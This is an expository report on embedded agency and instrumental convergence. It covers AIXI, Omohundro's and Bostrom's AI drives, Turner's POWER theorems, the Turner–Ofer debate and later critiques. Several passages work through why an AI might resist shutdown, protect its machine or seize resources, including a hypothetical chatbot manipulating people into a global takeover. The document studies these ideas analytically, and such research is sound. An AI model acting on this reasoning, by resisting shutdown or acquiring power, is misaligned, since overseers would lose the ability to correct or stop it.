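# Embedded agency and the incentive to exploit the environment

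## What it means for an agent to be part of its environment

An embedded agent is a decision-making system that runs inside the world it acts on. A household robot carries its processor around the house it cleans. A program that manages a company's servers usually runs on one of those servers. Events in the world can stop an embedded agent, alter it or give it more computing power, and the agent can cause some of these events itself. Most of the mathematics of rational choice instead describes an agent that receives information through a fixed input, acts through a fixed output, and cannot be harmed by the world it acts on.

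Since the late 2000s, several researchers have argued that capable AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and gather resources. It is less clear how much of that tendency would come from simply having a goal, and how much from the agent being part of the world it is trying to change.

### Agents, policies and a small example

In the standard vocabulary, an *agent* is whatever selects actions, and the *environment* is whatever responds to them. The environment is always in some *state*. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action given what the agent has observed. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state, or to each state and action, and the agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over time. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and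 a reward function. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history.

A sweeping robot works on a floor that is either clean or dirty, and at each step it can sweep or wait. A clean floor turns dirty with probability 0.2 per step, whatever the robot does. Sweeping a dirty floor cleans it with probability 0.9, while waiting leaves it dirty. The robot earns a reward of 1 for each step with a clean floor. Under the policy "sweep when dirty", the floor is clean about 82% of the time in the long run (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2)). Under "always wait", the robot earns no more reward once the floor gets dirty.

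This model leaves out the robot itself. It has no battery, processor or staircase, and the policy goes on issuing actions forever. One can add a third state, "robot broken", which no action leads out of, and give careless sweeping a small chance of ending there. This is crude, but it lets one calculate with ordinary tools how the risk of being stopped changes the best policy. Even then, the policy stays outside the model. It still issues an action in the broken state, but that action has no effect.

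Descriptions of current AI agents still separate the agent from its environment. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) defines an agent as a policy that takes the latest observation and a memory and returns an action, which may be a tool call, a message or a piece of text. Its equations treat the memory and the underlying model as part of the agent. On a real machine, though, part of that memory may be a file, which a tool that can write to the disk can change.

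### Alexei and Emmy

Discussions of the subject usually start with two characters from *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He observes the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function that turns button presses into pixels. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he is uncertain only about which one it is. He never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can affect his brain.

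Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. The first published version of the text, Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agents*, says she "is playing real life". She has no function to feed inputs into, and her choice of action is a fact about the world, like the weather. She is smaller than the world, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. She is also made of the same stuff as everything around her, so she can change herself and other things can change her.

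Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic". They list four properties of embedded agents, which lack well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of parts similar to the environment. These properties are related. For example, an agent can improve itself because it has parts, and a world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, which makes it unclear where its outputs end.

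"Cartesian" is another word for dualistic, after Descartes's separation of mind and body. Arbital's *Cartesian agent* describes two machines joined by a boundary that only sensory information and motor commands can cross, and contrasts them with a human being. An anvil dropped on a person's head sends a pain signal and also ends all further signals. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) uses the word differently, for the split between a language model and the software that runs its tools, and explicitly disclaims any metaphysical meaning. An agent can be Cartesian in that engineering sense even when both halves run on a machine that its tools can modify.

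Alexei is outside the game, but he has a body and is part of the physical environment of his house. Dualism describes an agent's relation to a particular environment, and modelling Alexei as separate from the game works well as long as nothing in the game affects the house.

Even the idea of choosing causes trouble for Emmy. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent that values only money, knows its own program, and can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that the five brings more than the ten, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. Suppose there were a proof of the statement "if the agent takes the five it gets $5, and if it takes the ten it gets nothing". The agent would find the proof and take the five, which would make the first half true. The second half would also be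 true, because the agent did not take the ten and logic counts any "if" statement with a false premise as true. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, any statement that provably has this property has a proof. So an agent that searches long enough takes the five dollars.

People take the ten anyway, and Demski and Garrabrant had no formal account of how. This matters for the rest of the report because any argument about incentives rests on claims of the form "the agent would do better if it did this", and there is no agreed theory of what such claims mean for an agent that can predict its own decision. The literature on AI incentives mostly relies on their everyday sense, which is reasonable but still lacks a formal basis.

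### AIXI, the ideal outsider

Alexei has a mathematical counterpart called AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives a simplified version in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\ldots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\ldots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

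AIXI's equation is easiest to read from the right. Each environment AIXI might be in is a program *q*. A universal Turing machine *U*, an idealised computer that can run any program, runs *q* on a sequence of actions *a* and returns the observations *o* and rewards *r* that would follow. Each program has a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a program ten bits longer than another counts about a thousandth as much. Programs whose output contradicts what AIXI has already observed drop out of the sum. The remaining programs give a weighted forecast. The alternating maxima and sums then select the action with the highest expected total reward from now (step *k*) to the end of AIXI's lifetime (step *m*), assuming AIXI also chooses as well as possible at every later step.

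The dualism is in the expression *U*(*q*, *a*). Actions enter the environment program as inputs from somewhere else. A program *q* can answer an action with zero reward for ever after, but no *q* can damage the maximisation that picks the next action. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, accordingly call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, an agent whose policy nothing in the environment can overwrite. (Hutter's earlier paper describes AIXI as "embedded" in an unknown environment, but there the word means only that the two interact.)

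*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI marks the upper limit of a formal measure of intelligence, which is expected reward over all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. Neither AIXI nor the measure is computable, so nobody can build AIXI. AIXI's hypotheses cover only environments that a computer can at least approximate from below, and AIXI itself can't be approximated this way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that none of AIXI's hypotheses can therefore describe a world that contains another AIXI, and the usual guarantees about its learning no longer apply there.

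Theorists have tried to model AIXI as part of its environment. Wyeth and Hutter analyse the most direct attempt, which treats the agent's actions as part of the data that its model has to explain. Even in an almost trivial environment, where each percept copies the preceding action, the probability that the model gives to the correct percepts falls towards zero for some action sequences. Those sequences are worst cases that the agent might never produce, and rescaling the probabilities restores learning in deterministic environments, so the result does not rule the method out.

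Wyeth and Hutter rate "reflective" AIXI more highly. It extends the hypotheses so that the agent and its possible environments have the same level of computability. But it still assumes unlimited computation, and they say it is unclear how such an agent would treat its own improvement. In the most extreme model, by Orseau and Ring, the agent is a set of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter say this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions explains much about intelligence.

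### Three senses of "inside"

When people say that an AI is "in the world", they may mean that its computation happens in the world, that its model of the world includes the AI itself, or that its goal concerns the world. Arguments in this field often shift between these meanings, though each can be true without the others.

Every AI system built so far is embedded in the sense that it is computed by hardware in the world, so this fact alone predicts little about how a system behaves. Hutter describes MC-AIXI-CTW, a practical approximation of AIXI that learned Pac-Man, noughts and crosses and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. It ran on an ordinary computer that anyone could have unplugged. Unplugging the computer would have ended the agent, but its model forecast only the observations and scores of a game, so this possibility had no influence on how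 it played.

A *self-model* is a matter of belief. It is the part of an agent's world-model that represents the machine computing it and what would happen if that machine changed. Such a model may be missing, partial or wrong. Suppose operators move an agent from one server to another and forget to update the text that tells it where it runs. The agent has a self-model, and any step it took to keep itself running would protect the wrong server. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes a common source of gaps. In many agents built on language models, the surrounding software holds the rules for stopping and retrying, and the model receives them only if that software writes them into its input. (A model trained on enough text about AI systems might still guess that such rules exist.)

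An agent can have some self-knowledge without having a self-model in this sense. Wyeth and Hutter discuss Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It predicts its own actions but does not represent the hardware that computes those predictions, and the agent and environment are still assumed to be independent.

An agent's *goal scope*, meaning what its goal is about, is a further, separate property. A route planner that minimises the fuel burnt by a fleet of lorries has a goal about the physical world, even though its model contains roads and lorries but no computer. By contrast, in *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) imagines an AI whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi, which have no physical location. If that AI has an accurate self-model, physical processors still matter to it as a means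 of calculating them.

Scope can also differ between two agents that share everything else. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro considers a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If the robot's goal is to make the number in the register as large as possible, it can run a sub-program that increments the register, without playing chess. Editing the register doesn't help if its goal is to win games. Robots with these two goals could have identical hardware and self-models.

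### Instrumental goals and how they converge

An *instrumental goal* is something an agent pursues because it helps with a further goal. For example, a person may want petrol only so they can drive to visit a friend. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with a wide range of final goals have reason to pursue the same instrumental goals.

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007; published in conference proceedings in 2008) describes the idea in terms of "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to model their own operation, improve themselves, protect their goals and the systems that measure success, avoid harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. In the talk, he applied this to the chess robot, which can't play chess once it is switched off. A capable enough robot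 would therefore resist being switched off, even though nobody gave it a goal about survival.

Bostrom makes a more guarded claim. He writes that some instrumental values are convergent, in that "their attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many final goals and in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. He objects to the word "drive" because it suggests the kind of urge people feel. For example, filing a tax return is a convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, even though they have no drive to do it.

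The difference between the two wordings matters. Omohundro predicts a tendency that persists until someone designs against it, while Bostrom asserts that there is a reason to act this way, which an agent may fail to notice and other reasons may easily outweigh. In Bostrom's own examples, an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own, one without efficient technology may use up more resources than it gathers, and one with equally powerful rivals may find that they already hold everything worth taking. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* adds other exceptions, such as an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, and a weaker AI that destroys itself to make room for a stronger one with the same goal. These exceptions are consistent with Bostrom's thesis, which covers a wide range of goals but not all of them. They count more against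 the stronger reading, on which any advanced system will behave like the chess robot by default.

*Instrumental exploitation* means using or altering parts of the environment that the goal does not mention, because doing so serves the goal. The sweeping robot exploits a wall socket when it recharges, and exploits the cat if it shuts the cat outside to keep the floor clean. The term is neutral, and most cases are as ordinary as recharging. *Drastic global change* is a change to most of the environment, as opposed to the part where the task lies.

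An AI instructed to turn the whole planet into paperclips would cause drastic global change by doing exactly what its goal describes. The troubling case is an AI with a modest goal and enormous effects. In Bostrom's extreme example, a superintelligence that cared only about one small region of space could still have reason to gather resources from the rest of the cosmos, to build defences for that region and computers to plan its use. He attaches conditions, above all that expansion takes few resources and that no comparable rival stands in the way.

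### Moving one agent across the boundary

Several of Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments depend on embeddedness, though neither mentions it in his definition. Self-preservation can be useful only to an agent that its environment can destroy. The argument for acquiring resources depends on embeddedness only in part. Steel and fuel help an agent build things wherever the agent runs, but extra processors help it think only if its thinking runs on hardware in its environment.

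Comparing two agents with the same goal and intelligence, one outside its environment and one inside, can show how being embedded changes an agent's incentives. The embedded agent could have a reason to guard its own machine, which the outside agent lacks because it has no machine in the environment. The embedded agent might also have more reason to gather resources, because it can spend them on itself as well as on its task. But it might have less reason to cause some kinds of large-scale disruption. If flooding the building were the quickest way to wash the floor, an outside agent could flood it at no risk to itself, while an embedded agent would risk water damage to its own machine.

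A comparison between an agent outside its environment and one inside it should specify the sense in which the agent is "inside". If only the hardware moves into the environment and the agent has no self-model, its plans stay exactly the same, and only what can happen to it changes. If its goal also changes, for example from winning games to raising a number in a register, any new behaviour may come entirely from the new goal.

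It is hard to move an agent into its environment while holding its intelligence fixed. Hutter did this informally when he imagined a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain, whose reward depended partly on its battery and the condition of its body and partly on a teacher. He thought it would probably improve itself, since that helps to increase reward, and left open whether it could learn self-preservation or would need some of it built in. He acknowledged that these were conjectures. They also can't be tested by experiment, because AIXI is uncomputable and so can't exist inside a computable world. A fair test needs an agent limited enough to describe both inside and outside its environment. The sweeping robot can serve as a first example, with two states when it is outside its environment and a third, "broken", when it is part of it.

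## The same agent placed outside and inside its world

Alex Turner, then a doctoral student working on power-seeking AI, and a commenter called Ofer discussed such a comparison at length online, using the example of a chatbot that sells things. Ofer wanted a realistic model that records the position of every atom on a planet like Earth. But it was unclear what should happen next in that model when the computer running the chatbot is down.

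Ofer's solution was to remove the computer. At each step the agent chooses a string of text, which appears somewhere in the world by magic, and nothing that happens in the world can stop the next string from appearing. Customers can read the text and act on it, so the right text might trick a customer into running a harmful program or have any other effect that words can have.

Without a computer, the chatbot is a dualistic agent, like Alexei with his controller, except that its goal can be about the physical world. Turner and Ofer disagreed about whether such an agent would tend to seize control of that world.

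### What POWER averages over

The discussion was about a theory that Turner had built with four colleagues. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it with a quantity they write in capitals:

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

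Here *s* is a state, *R* is a reward function, and *V*\* is the most reward that any policy could expect to collect from *s* onwards if *R* were the goal. A reward that arrives *t* steps from now is multiplied by γ*ᵗ*, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. 𝔼 is an average over reward functions drawn from a probability distribution 𝒟. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the current state, because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The fraction in front turns the total into a rate per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

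The POWER of a state *s* is how well an optimal agent would do from *s*, averaged over the goals in 𝒟. The agent's actual goal gets no special weight. A state has high POWER if someone who did not yet know what they wanted could expect to do well from there. POWER depends on 𝒟, and Turner and colleagues point out that if 𝒟 contains only the goal of being shut down, the shutdown state has the highest POWER.

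### Three choices

An agent makes three choices in a row, each between two moves, and then stays forever in one of eight final states. Each final state has a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and there is no reward along the way. The discount rate is so close to 1 that the agent hardly cares how soon it arrives.

If the agent is outside its world, each first move lets it reach a different four of the eight endings. The best ending is equally likely to be in either group, so half of all reward functions favour one first move and half favour the other. POWER is also the same after either move, because the highest of *n* such random rewards averages *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 4/5 for four endings.

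In the second case, the agent runs on a machine in that world, and one of its first moves switches the machine off. The agent then makes no more choices, so only one ending remains, while the other move leaves four. Each of the five endings is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is optimal for 80% of reward functions. POWER is 4/5 after staying on and 1/2, the average of a single random reward, after switching off.

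Moving the agent inside its world lowers its POWER at the start from 8/9 to 5/6, because it removes three of the eight endings. The agent is weaker inside, but only there does it have something to guard.

This calculation depends on how many endings the agent can choose between. Suppose that after the machine is switched off, the world cycles forever through a thousand states, each with its own random reward. POWER after switching off is still 1/2, because the agent cannot choose among those states and gets their average reward. Staying on even becomes optimal for a larger share of reward functions, because the average of a thousand random rewards is almost always close to 1/2, and the best of four random rewards beats 1/2 about 94% of the time.

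The result also depends on how heavily the agent discounts later rewards. It reaches the "off" ending after one step and the others after three. With a discount rate of 0.5, the two extra steps cut a reward to a quarter of its value, and switching off is then optimal for 80% of reward functions.

### One goal and most goals

If every sequence of strings leads to its own state of the world, Ofer's chatbot is in the same position as the outside agent. Each string leaves open as many futures as any other, and if rewards are random and independent, POWER is the same everywhere. Ofer first raised this point, and Turner agreed.

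Ofer still thought that the chatbot could have reason to take over. Suppose its goal is to maximize the total that customers pay over a long period. The best string might then manipulate a customer into launching a process that captures most of the world's connected computers. That process would then manipulate most people so that nobody could interfere while the payment records filled up. Turner objected that this was only one goal, whereas he took instrumental convergence to be a claim about most goals. He saw no reason why most goals should favour one string over another. He also asked what risk the agent faced, given that nobody could affect it.

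Ofer answered that if the chatbot's text sets off a program that makes huge payments appear, a bank employee may notice and shut the program down. The chatbot would go on writing, but its scheme would be over. An agent outside the world can therefore have reason to protect its tools.

Both positions are consistent with the example with eight endings. Suppose one ending is a takeover in which the company's account shows trillions of dollars. An agent whose goal is to maximize total payments would choose it. But among random reward functions, the takeover is best for one in eight, the same as every other ending. So a particular outside agent may be very dangerous even if goals in general don't favor takeover over the other endings.

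How reassuring this is depends on whether real goals resemble random ones. A random reward function over complete descriptions of the world may give very different rewards to two worlds that differ by one atom, and it is hard to see why anyone would build a system with such a goal. Ofer suggested weighting each goal by the chance of meeting an AI that has it, which should favour goals with short descriptions. Turner replied that POWER can be computed for that distribution too, but he doubted that a tendency would appear and thought it was up to Ofer to show one.

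A small change to the example suggests that a tendency to seize resources can appear even when the agent has no machine to protect. The outside agent's first move is now either to seize a factory or to leave it alone, and each move leaves four possible endings. If the agent seizes the factory, the endings contain 0, 10, 20 or 30 lorries. If it leaves the factory alone, all four endings contain no lorries and differ in other respects. The goal depends only on the number of lorries, with a random reward for each of the four numbers. Seizing the factory is strictly better for three-quarters of these goals and is never worse.

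Turner's conclusion about the chatbot therefore holds for goals that treat every state of the world as a separate case. But most goals that people write down depend on one feature of the world, and an outside agent with such a goal may have a general reason to gather resources.

### Which states to count

Counting endings requires deciding when two endings are different, and Ofer thought that this gave the modeller too much freedom. Suppose a student describes everything she does in a blog that nobody reads. If the modeller includes the blog's text in the state, two different courses of action never lead to the same state, and all states have the same POWER. Ofer generalised the blog to an "action log", a record of everything the agent has done that a modeller could add to any model without affecting anything else in it. It seemed absurd that adding such a log could remove the incentive to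 survive.

The three-choice example shows how the log would do this. If the agent is inside its world and switches itself off, but the log still records two more choices on its behalf, switching off leads to four endings that differ only in what the log contains. If goals range over the whole state, including the log, each first move leads to four distinct endings and neither move is favoured. If goals ignore the log, the four "off" endings all have the same reward and the figure returns to 80%.

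Turner accepted that the incentive disappears for random goals over the enlarged states, but argued that Ofer's log was odd. A security camera also films a robot's actions, but a destroyed robot can no longer affect the film. The log would keep recording the choices of an agent that no longer exists in the world. Turner argued that this makes it a channel from outside, which is why it brings back the result for the outside agent. Ofer replied that many complex worlds contain such a record anyway, because in a deterministic, reversible world one can work out past actions from the present state. Ofer allowed an exception where different actions have exactly the same effect. A stopped machine seems to be a clear case, since whatever the agent "would have chosen" changes nothing.

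Turner also granted that the goals people might want to give an AI are highly structured, and that one should still expect instrumental convergence in practice. By this stage the two disagreed less than their tone suggested, since neither believed that random goals over complete world-states describe the systems people will build.

A similar complaint concerns the video game Pac-Man, which ends in a single state when a ghost catches the player. One could claim that this state is five googolplex states that look alike, so the player would be caught in most of the possible endings. Turner once accepted that the theory was subjective in this way but later changed his mind. The rules of the game, together with the way a designer encodes the agent's observations and actions, determine which states there are. If the agent's input is the game screen, its reward function cannot distinguish five googolplex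 versions of the same screen. If it could, Turner wrote, optimal policies really would tend to run into the ghost.

Another commenter replied that this only moves the freedom to the choice of encoding. A designer could encode everything that follows an escape from the ghost as one state, "live happily ever after", and survival would then offer no more endings than death. Turner answered that the encoding is a fact about the system someone builds, and that forecasters should consider the encodings people are likely to use. This works well for Pac-Man but is harder to apply to an AI that learned its goal in training, because nobody has a list of the differences that matter to that goal.

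### What the theorems prove

Turner and colleagues use "most" in a special sense, based on the ways of reassigning the same rewards to different states. An action tends to be optimal if, for every reward function, at least as many of these reassignments favour it as favour the alternative. In the example with the machine, if the five endings have rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, there are 120 ways to assign them, and 96 put the 5 on an ending that requires staying on. An even split would also satisfy the definition.

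The theorems that cover every discount rate require an exact symmetry. If the futures available from one state include a step-for-step copy of those available from another, with only the states' names changed, then the first state has at least as much POWER for most reward functions. Under similar conditions, the action that keeps more options open tends to be optimal. The three-choice example doesn't meet these conditions because the "off" ending arrives two steps early.

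A further theorem concerns agents that maximise average reward over unlimited time, so that only the long-run pattern of states matters to them. Such agents tend to end up in larger sets of long-run patterns, so they tend not to end up in any one particular resting state when others are available. Models often represent shutdown as a state with no way out, and Turner and colleagues conclude that these agents tend to avoid it. In their example, a Pac-Man player would die by going left but can reach thousands of long-run patterns by going elsewhere. Most reward functions favour staying alive there, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's own score.

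The Pac-Man example also shows that the theorems do not require an embedded agent. The ghosts cannot affect the hardware that runs the game-playing program. The program's incentive comes from the "game over" state, after which its choices make no difference. Ofer made the same point with a robot whose moving parts are stuck in a box, which is equivalent to being dead under the theory. The sales chatbot differs from these agents because Ofer defined it so that it can never lose its influence. Being embedded matters because it allows an agent to lose its influence without any special rule. Anything that stops the machine also ends the agent's choices, unless a copy is running somewhere else.

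POWER can also be a poor guide to what an optimal agent does. In one small environment that Turner and colleagues describe, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with 2/3, yet north-east is the better move for two-thirds of reward functions. From the northern state, the agent can reach both north-eastern endings and a third. But for most reward functions the best ending is one of the north-eastern two, and going north is a longer way to reach it.

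All these results are about optimal policies in environments with finitely many states that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues say that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent agents will seek power. They offer only a conjecture about resources, namely that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate them at the expense of others. (Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares have a separate model that deals with resources directly.)

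Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to many suboptimal decision procedures and shows that the share of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the power at stake. Turner also predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. This prediction is much stronger than any of the theorems, and his own argument against Ofer implies that it can't apply to an agent whose influence nothing can reduce. He later criticised the original paper for assuming that a trained agent aims at the reward used to train it.

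### Does the count predict behaviour?

The most detailed recent criticism is *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, by the philosopher Thorstad (2026). It begins by separating three claims that discussions often merge: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. The third claim is much stronger than the other two. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

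Thorstad thinks the theorems suggest that an agent will resist being switched off, which is not the conclusion that the argument for catastrophe needs. This is a good answer to someone who says we could simply switch off an AI that was trying to disempower humanity, but it gives no reason to think that an AI would try. An agent that wants to save the whales also has reason to keep its options open. Drawing on the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, Thorstad adds that disempowering humans might even close off options, since it would leave the agent with fewer others to deal with. This seems correct about catastrophe, but it is a weaker objection to the narrower claim that an embedded agent has a reason to keep its machine running that the chatbot lacks.

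Thorstad's next objection is again about how states are counted. Suppose that designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. With ten possible endings in Dreamland and four outside it, 10/14 of reward functions, or 71%, would favour it. If Turner and colleagues accept this, designers can easily remedy the danger by adding a Dreamland. If they reply that a sensible agent would regard Dreamland's states as much the same, they can no longer infer much from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

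Turner's remarks about the ghost suggest the reply that the answer depends on whether the agent's goal distinguishes one sheep from another. But this confirms Thorstad's main point, because we then can't draw a conclusion from the shape of the environment without knowing something about the goal. Dreamland is also safe only by stipulation. An embedded agent needs a working machine to count sheep on, so if anything in the world can harm that machine, the agent has the same reason as before to protect it.

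One can defend the value of survival without counting states. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, compares the sets of prospects open to an agent, where a prospect is a probability for each possible outcome. A destroyed agent has one prospect left. If a surviving agent could bring about the same prospect by doing nothing, survival offers everything that destruction offers and usually more. In the three-choice example, this means an agent that stays on can also reach the "off" ending by idling. Staying on is then strictly better for 80% of reward functions and makes no difference for the other 20%. Splitting the "off" ending into a million versions would not reverse this, since the idle agent could reach them too.

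Tarsney acknowledges that the assumption about idling is an idealisation. It fails for a goal such as saving electricity, because an idle machine still draws current. He also thinks real choices rarely have this neat form, because most actions open some possibilities and close others. He proves that no measure of power that predicts the choices of random agents can rank every pair of options, but he expects such predictions to work better for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

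Thorstad's last objection is to the reassignment of rewards itself. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more reassignments that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime. Likewise, if training reliably gives an AI decent values, it hardly matters how many other assignments of value would have made it resist shutdown.

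Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They present their result as what to expect from an arbitrary reward function "in the absence of prior information", and note that designers try to specify good ones. The 80% is best understood as a starting estimate for someone who knows nothing about the agent's goal, and they should adjust it as soon as they learn anything about that goal. Ofer and Thorstad would adjust it in opposite directions. Ofer thought that the simple goals people might actually give an AI would reward takeover even where random goals do not. Thorstad thinks that a well-trained system will be much safer than a random one. As support, he reports that GPT-4o, when asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, refused and gave sensible moral reasons. That is some evidence that the model understands what people want, but only weak evidence of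 what it would do as an agent with tools.

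## Why an embedded agent protects itself

The 80% in the three-choice example is the share of random goals for which staying on is the better choice. It doesn't measure how much an agent with one particular goal would give up to stay on. That amount matters because an agent that spends a second saving its files is not a serious concern, but one that drops its task for a week to guard its server might be.

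An embedded agent pursues its goal through future actions that depend on a machine, and events in the world can stop that machine. Keeping the machine running therefore serves almost any goal that still needs the agent's work. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the words "drive" and "goal" for this kind of behaviour and prefers "unintended instrumental actions". His term fits the argument well, because the agent needs no separate motive to protect itself and does so through the same calculation that produces its other actions.

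### What survival is worth

In an example with invented numbers, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each step in which it works. After each step there is a 1% chance, called the *hazard*, that its machine fails for good. With a constant hazard *h*, the agent expects to run for 1/*h* steps, so here it expects 100 steps and a total reward of 100. It can also take precautions, such as moving to a more reliable server, that cut the hazard to 0.1% and raise its expected working life to 1,000 steps. It earns nothing while taking them, and the hazard stays at 1% until they are finished.

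If the precautions take *n* steps, the agent lives to benefit from them with probability 0.99ⁿ. They are worth taking as long as

$$0.99^{n}\times 1000 > 100,$$

which holds up to *n* = 229. So an agent with an open-ended goal does best to stop work for more than twice its expected lifetime, even though it has only a 10% chance of surviving that long.

Now suppose the task ends after 50 steps, whatever happens. Without precautions the agent expects 39.5 steps of work. With them it expects

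$$0.99^{n}\times\frac{1-0.999^{\,50-n}}{0.001}$$

steps, which is 40.5 if the precautions take six steps and 39.2 if they take seven. The same protection is now worth only 6 idle steps.

The agent will spend few steps on precautions mainly because of the deadline, rather than because the task is small. If it must complete 50 steps of work, with no deadline and no credit for a partial job, it succeeds 61% of the time without precautions, and it would spend up to 44 idle steps on them. Impatience has much the same effect as a deadline, and an agent with an open-ended goal and a discount rate of 0.95 would give up only 2 steps.

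An agent has much less to protect if a reliable replacement takes over after it fails. Over a run of 1,000 steps, the precautions are worth about 170 idle steps if a failure is final, but about 40 if an engineer always has an identical agent running five steps later and the goal doesn't depend on which copy does the work.

A dualistic agent faces no such hazard, so it would not give up even one step for a safer server. Like Ofer's chatbot, though, it might still protect its tools.

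All these figures assume that running is better than not running. Suppose instead that 2 is subtracted from the reward for each working step, so that the agent gets −1 per step and still gets 0 after a failure. Its expected total is now −100, and its best plan is to break its machine at once. The subtraction can change the best plan because the agent can die. If it always ran for a fixed number of steps, every plan would lose the same amount and the best plan would stay the same. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) finds that the tendency of AIXI and similar agents to preserve themselves also depends on the range of possible rewards.

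The paper tentatively proposes using this as a tripwire. Designers would choose rewards that make the agent destroy itself once it becomes competent enough, instead of improving itself further. The paper also concedes that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, because someone has to give it a relatively safe way to destroy itself.

### Writing the agent's code into the world

The hazard example assumes that the agent can die. The computer scientists Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring looked for a more general treatment in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (2011). They first consider agents modelled closely on AIXI that can change their own code, in environments that can read this code but not alter it, so the only threat to an agent is the agent itself.

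One test of the agents is an offer called the Simpleton Gambit. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes the offer: the agent can have an extremely high reward, more than it could get in any other way, if it first makes itself unable to do anything except one default action. An agent that maximises utility accepts. If it has misread the situation and the offer is false, it ends up with very little and can't do anything about it. Such an agent will therefore give up its survival for a large enough reward. In the hazard example, a reward a little over 100 is enough, or a little over 1,000 once the agent has taken its precautions.

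In a companion paper, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, let the environment write the agent's code as well as read it. The important change is in how the agent values the future. Leaving out the weights for different times, a dualistic agent values an action *a* after a history *h* as

$$V(h,a)=\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid ha)\,\bigl[u(h')+\max_{a'}V(h',a')\bigr].$$

Here ρ is the probability that the agent assigns to each observation *o*, *h*′ is the history with *a* and *o* added, and *u* is the utility of that history. The "max" means that the agent expects to choose the best available action next time, and every time after that. The modifiable agent uses

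$$V(h,a)=\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid ha)\,\bigl[u(h')+V(h',c(h'))\bigr],$$

where *c* is whatever program the environment has left in the agent's memory and *c*(*h*′) is the action that this program will select. If the environment has replaced the program with a worse one, the second formula counts the worse actions.

Suppose an agent has 100 steps left and can earn 1 per step by working or 0 by waiting. It can first collect a bonus of 5 by stepping next to a strong magnet, which will scramble its computer so that it works or waits at random from then on. Under the first formula, taking the bonus is worth 105 in total, compared with 100 for staying away. Under the second, taking it is worth only 55. An agent using the first formula and one using the second want the same thing and may know the same facts about magnets, but only the second agent has a reason to avoid the magnet.

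*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, 2016) gives a general condition for when the ability to modify itself does an agent no harm. The agent's value function must account for the consequences of the modification and evaluate the future using the agent's current utility function. Ring and Orseau's second formula does both, but their first does not account for the consequences of the modification.

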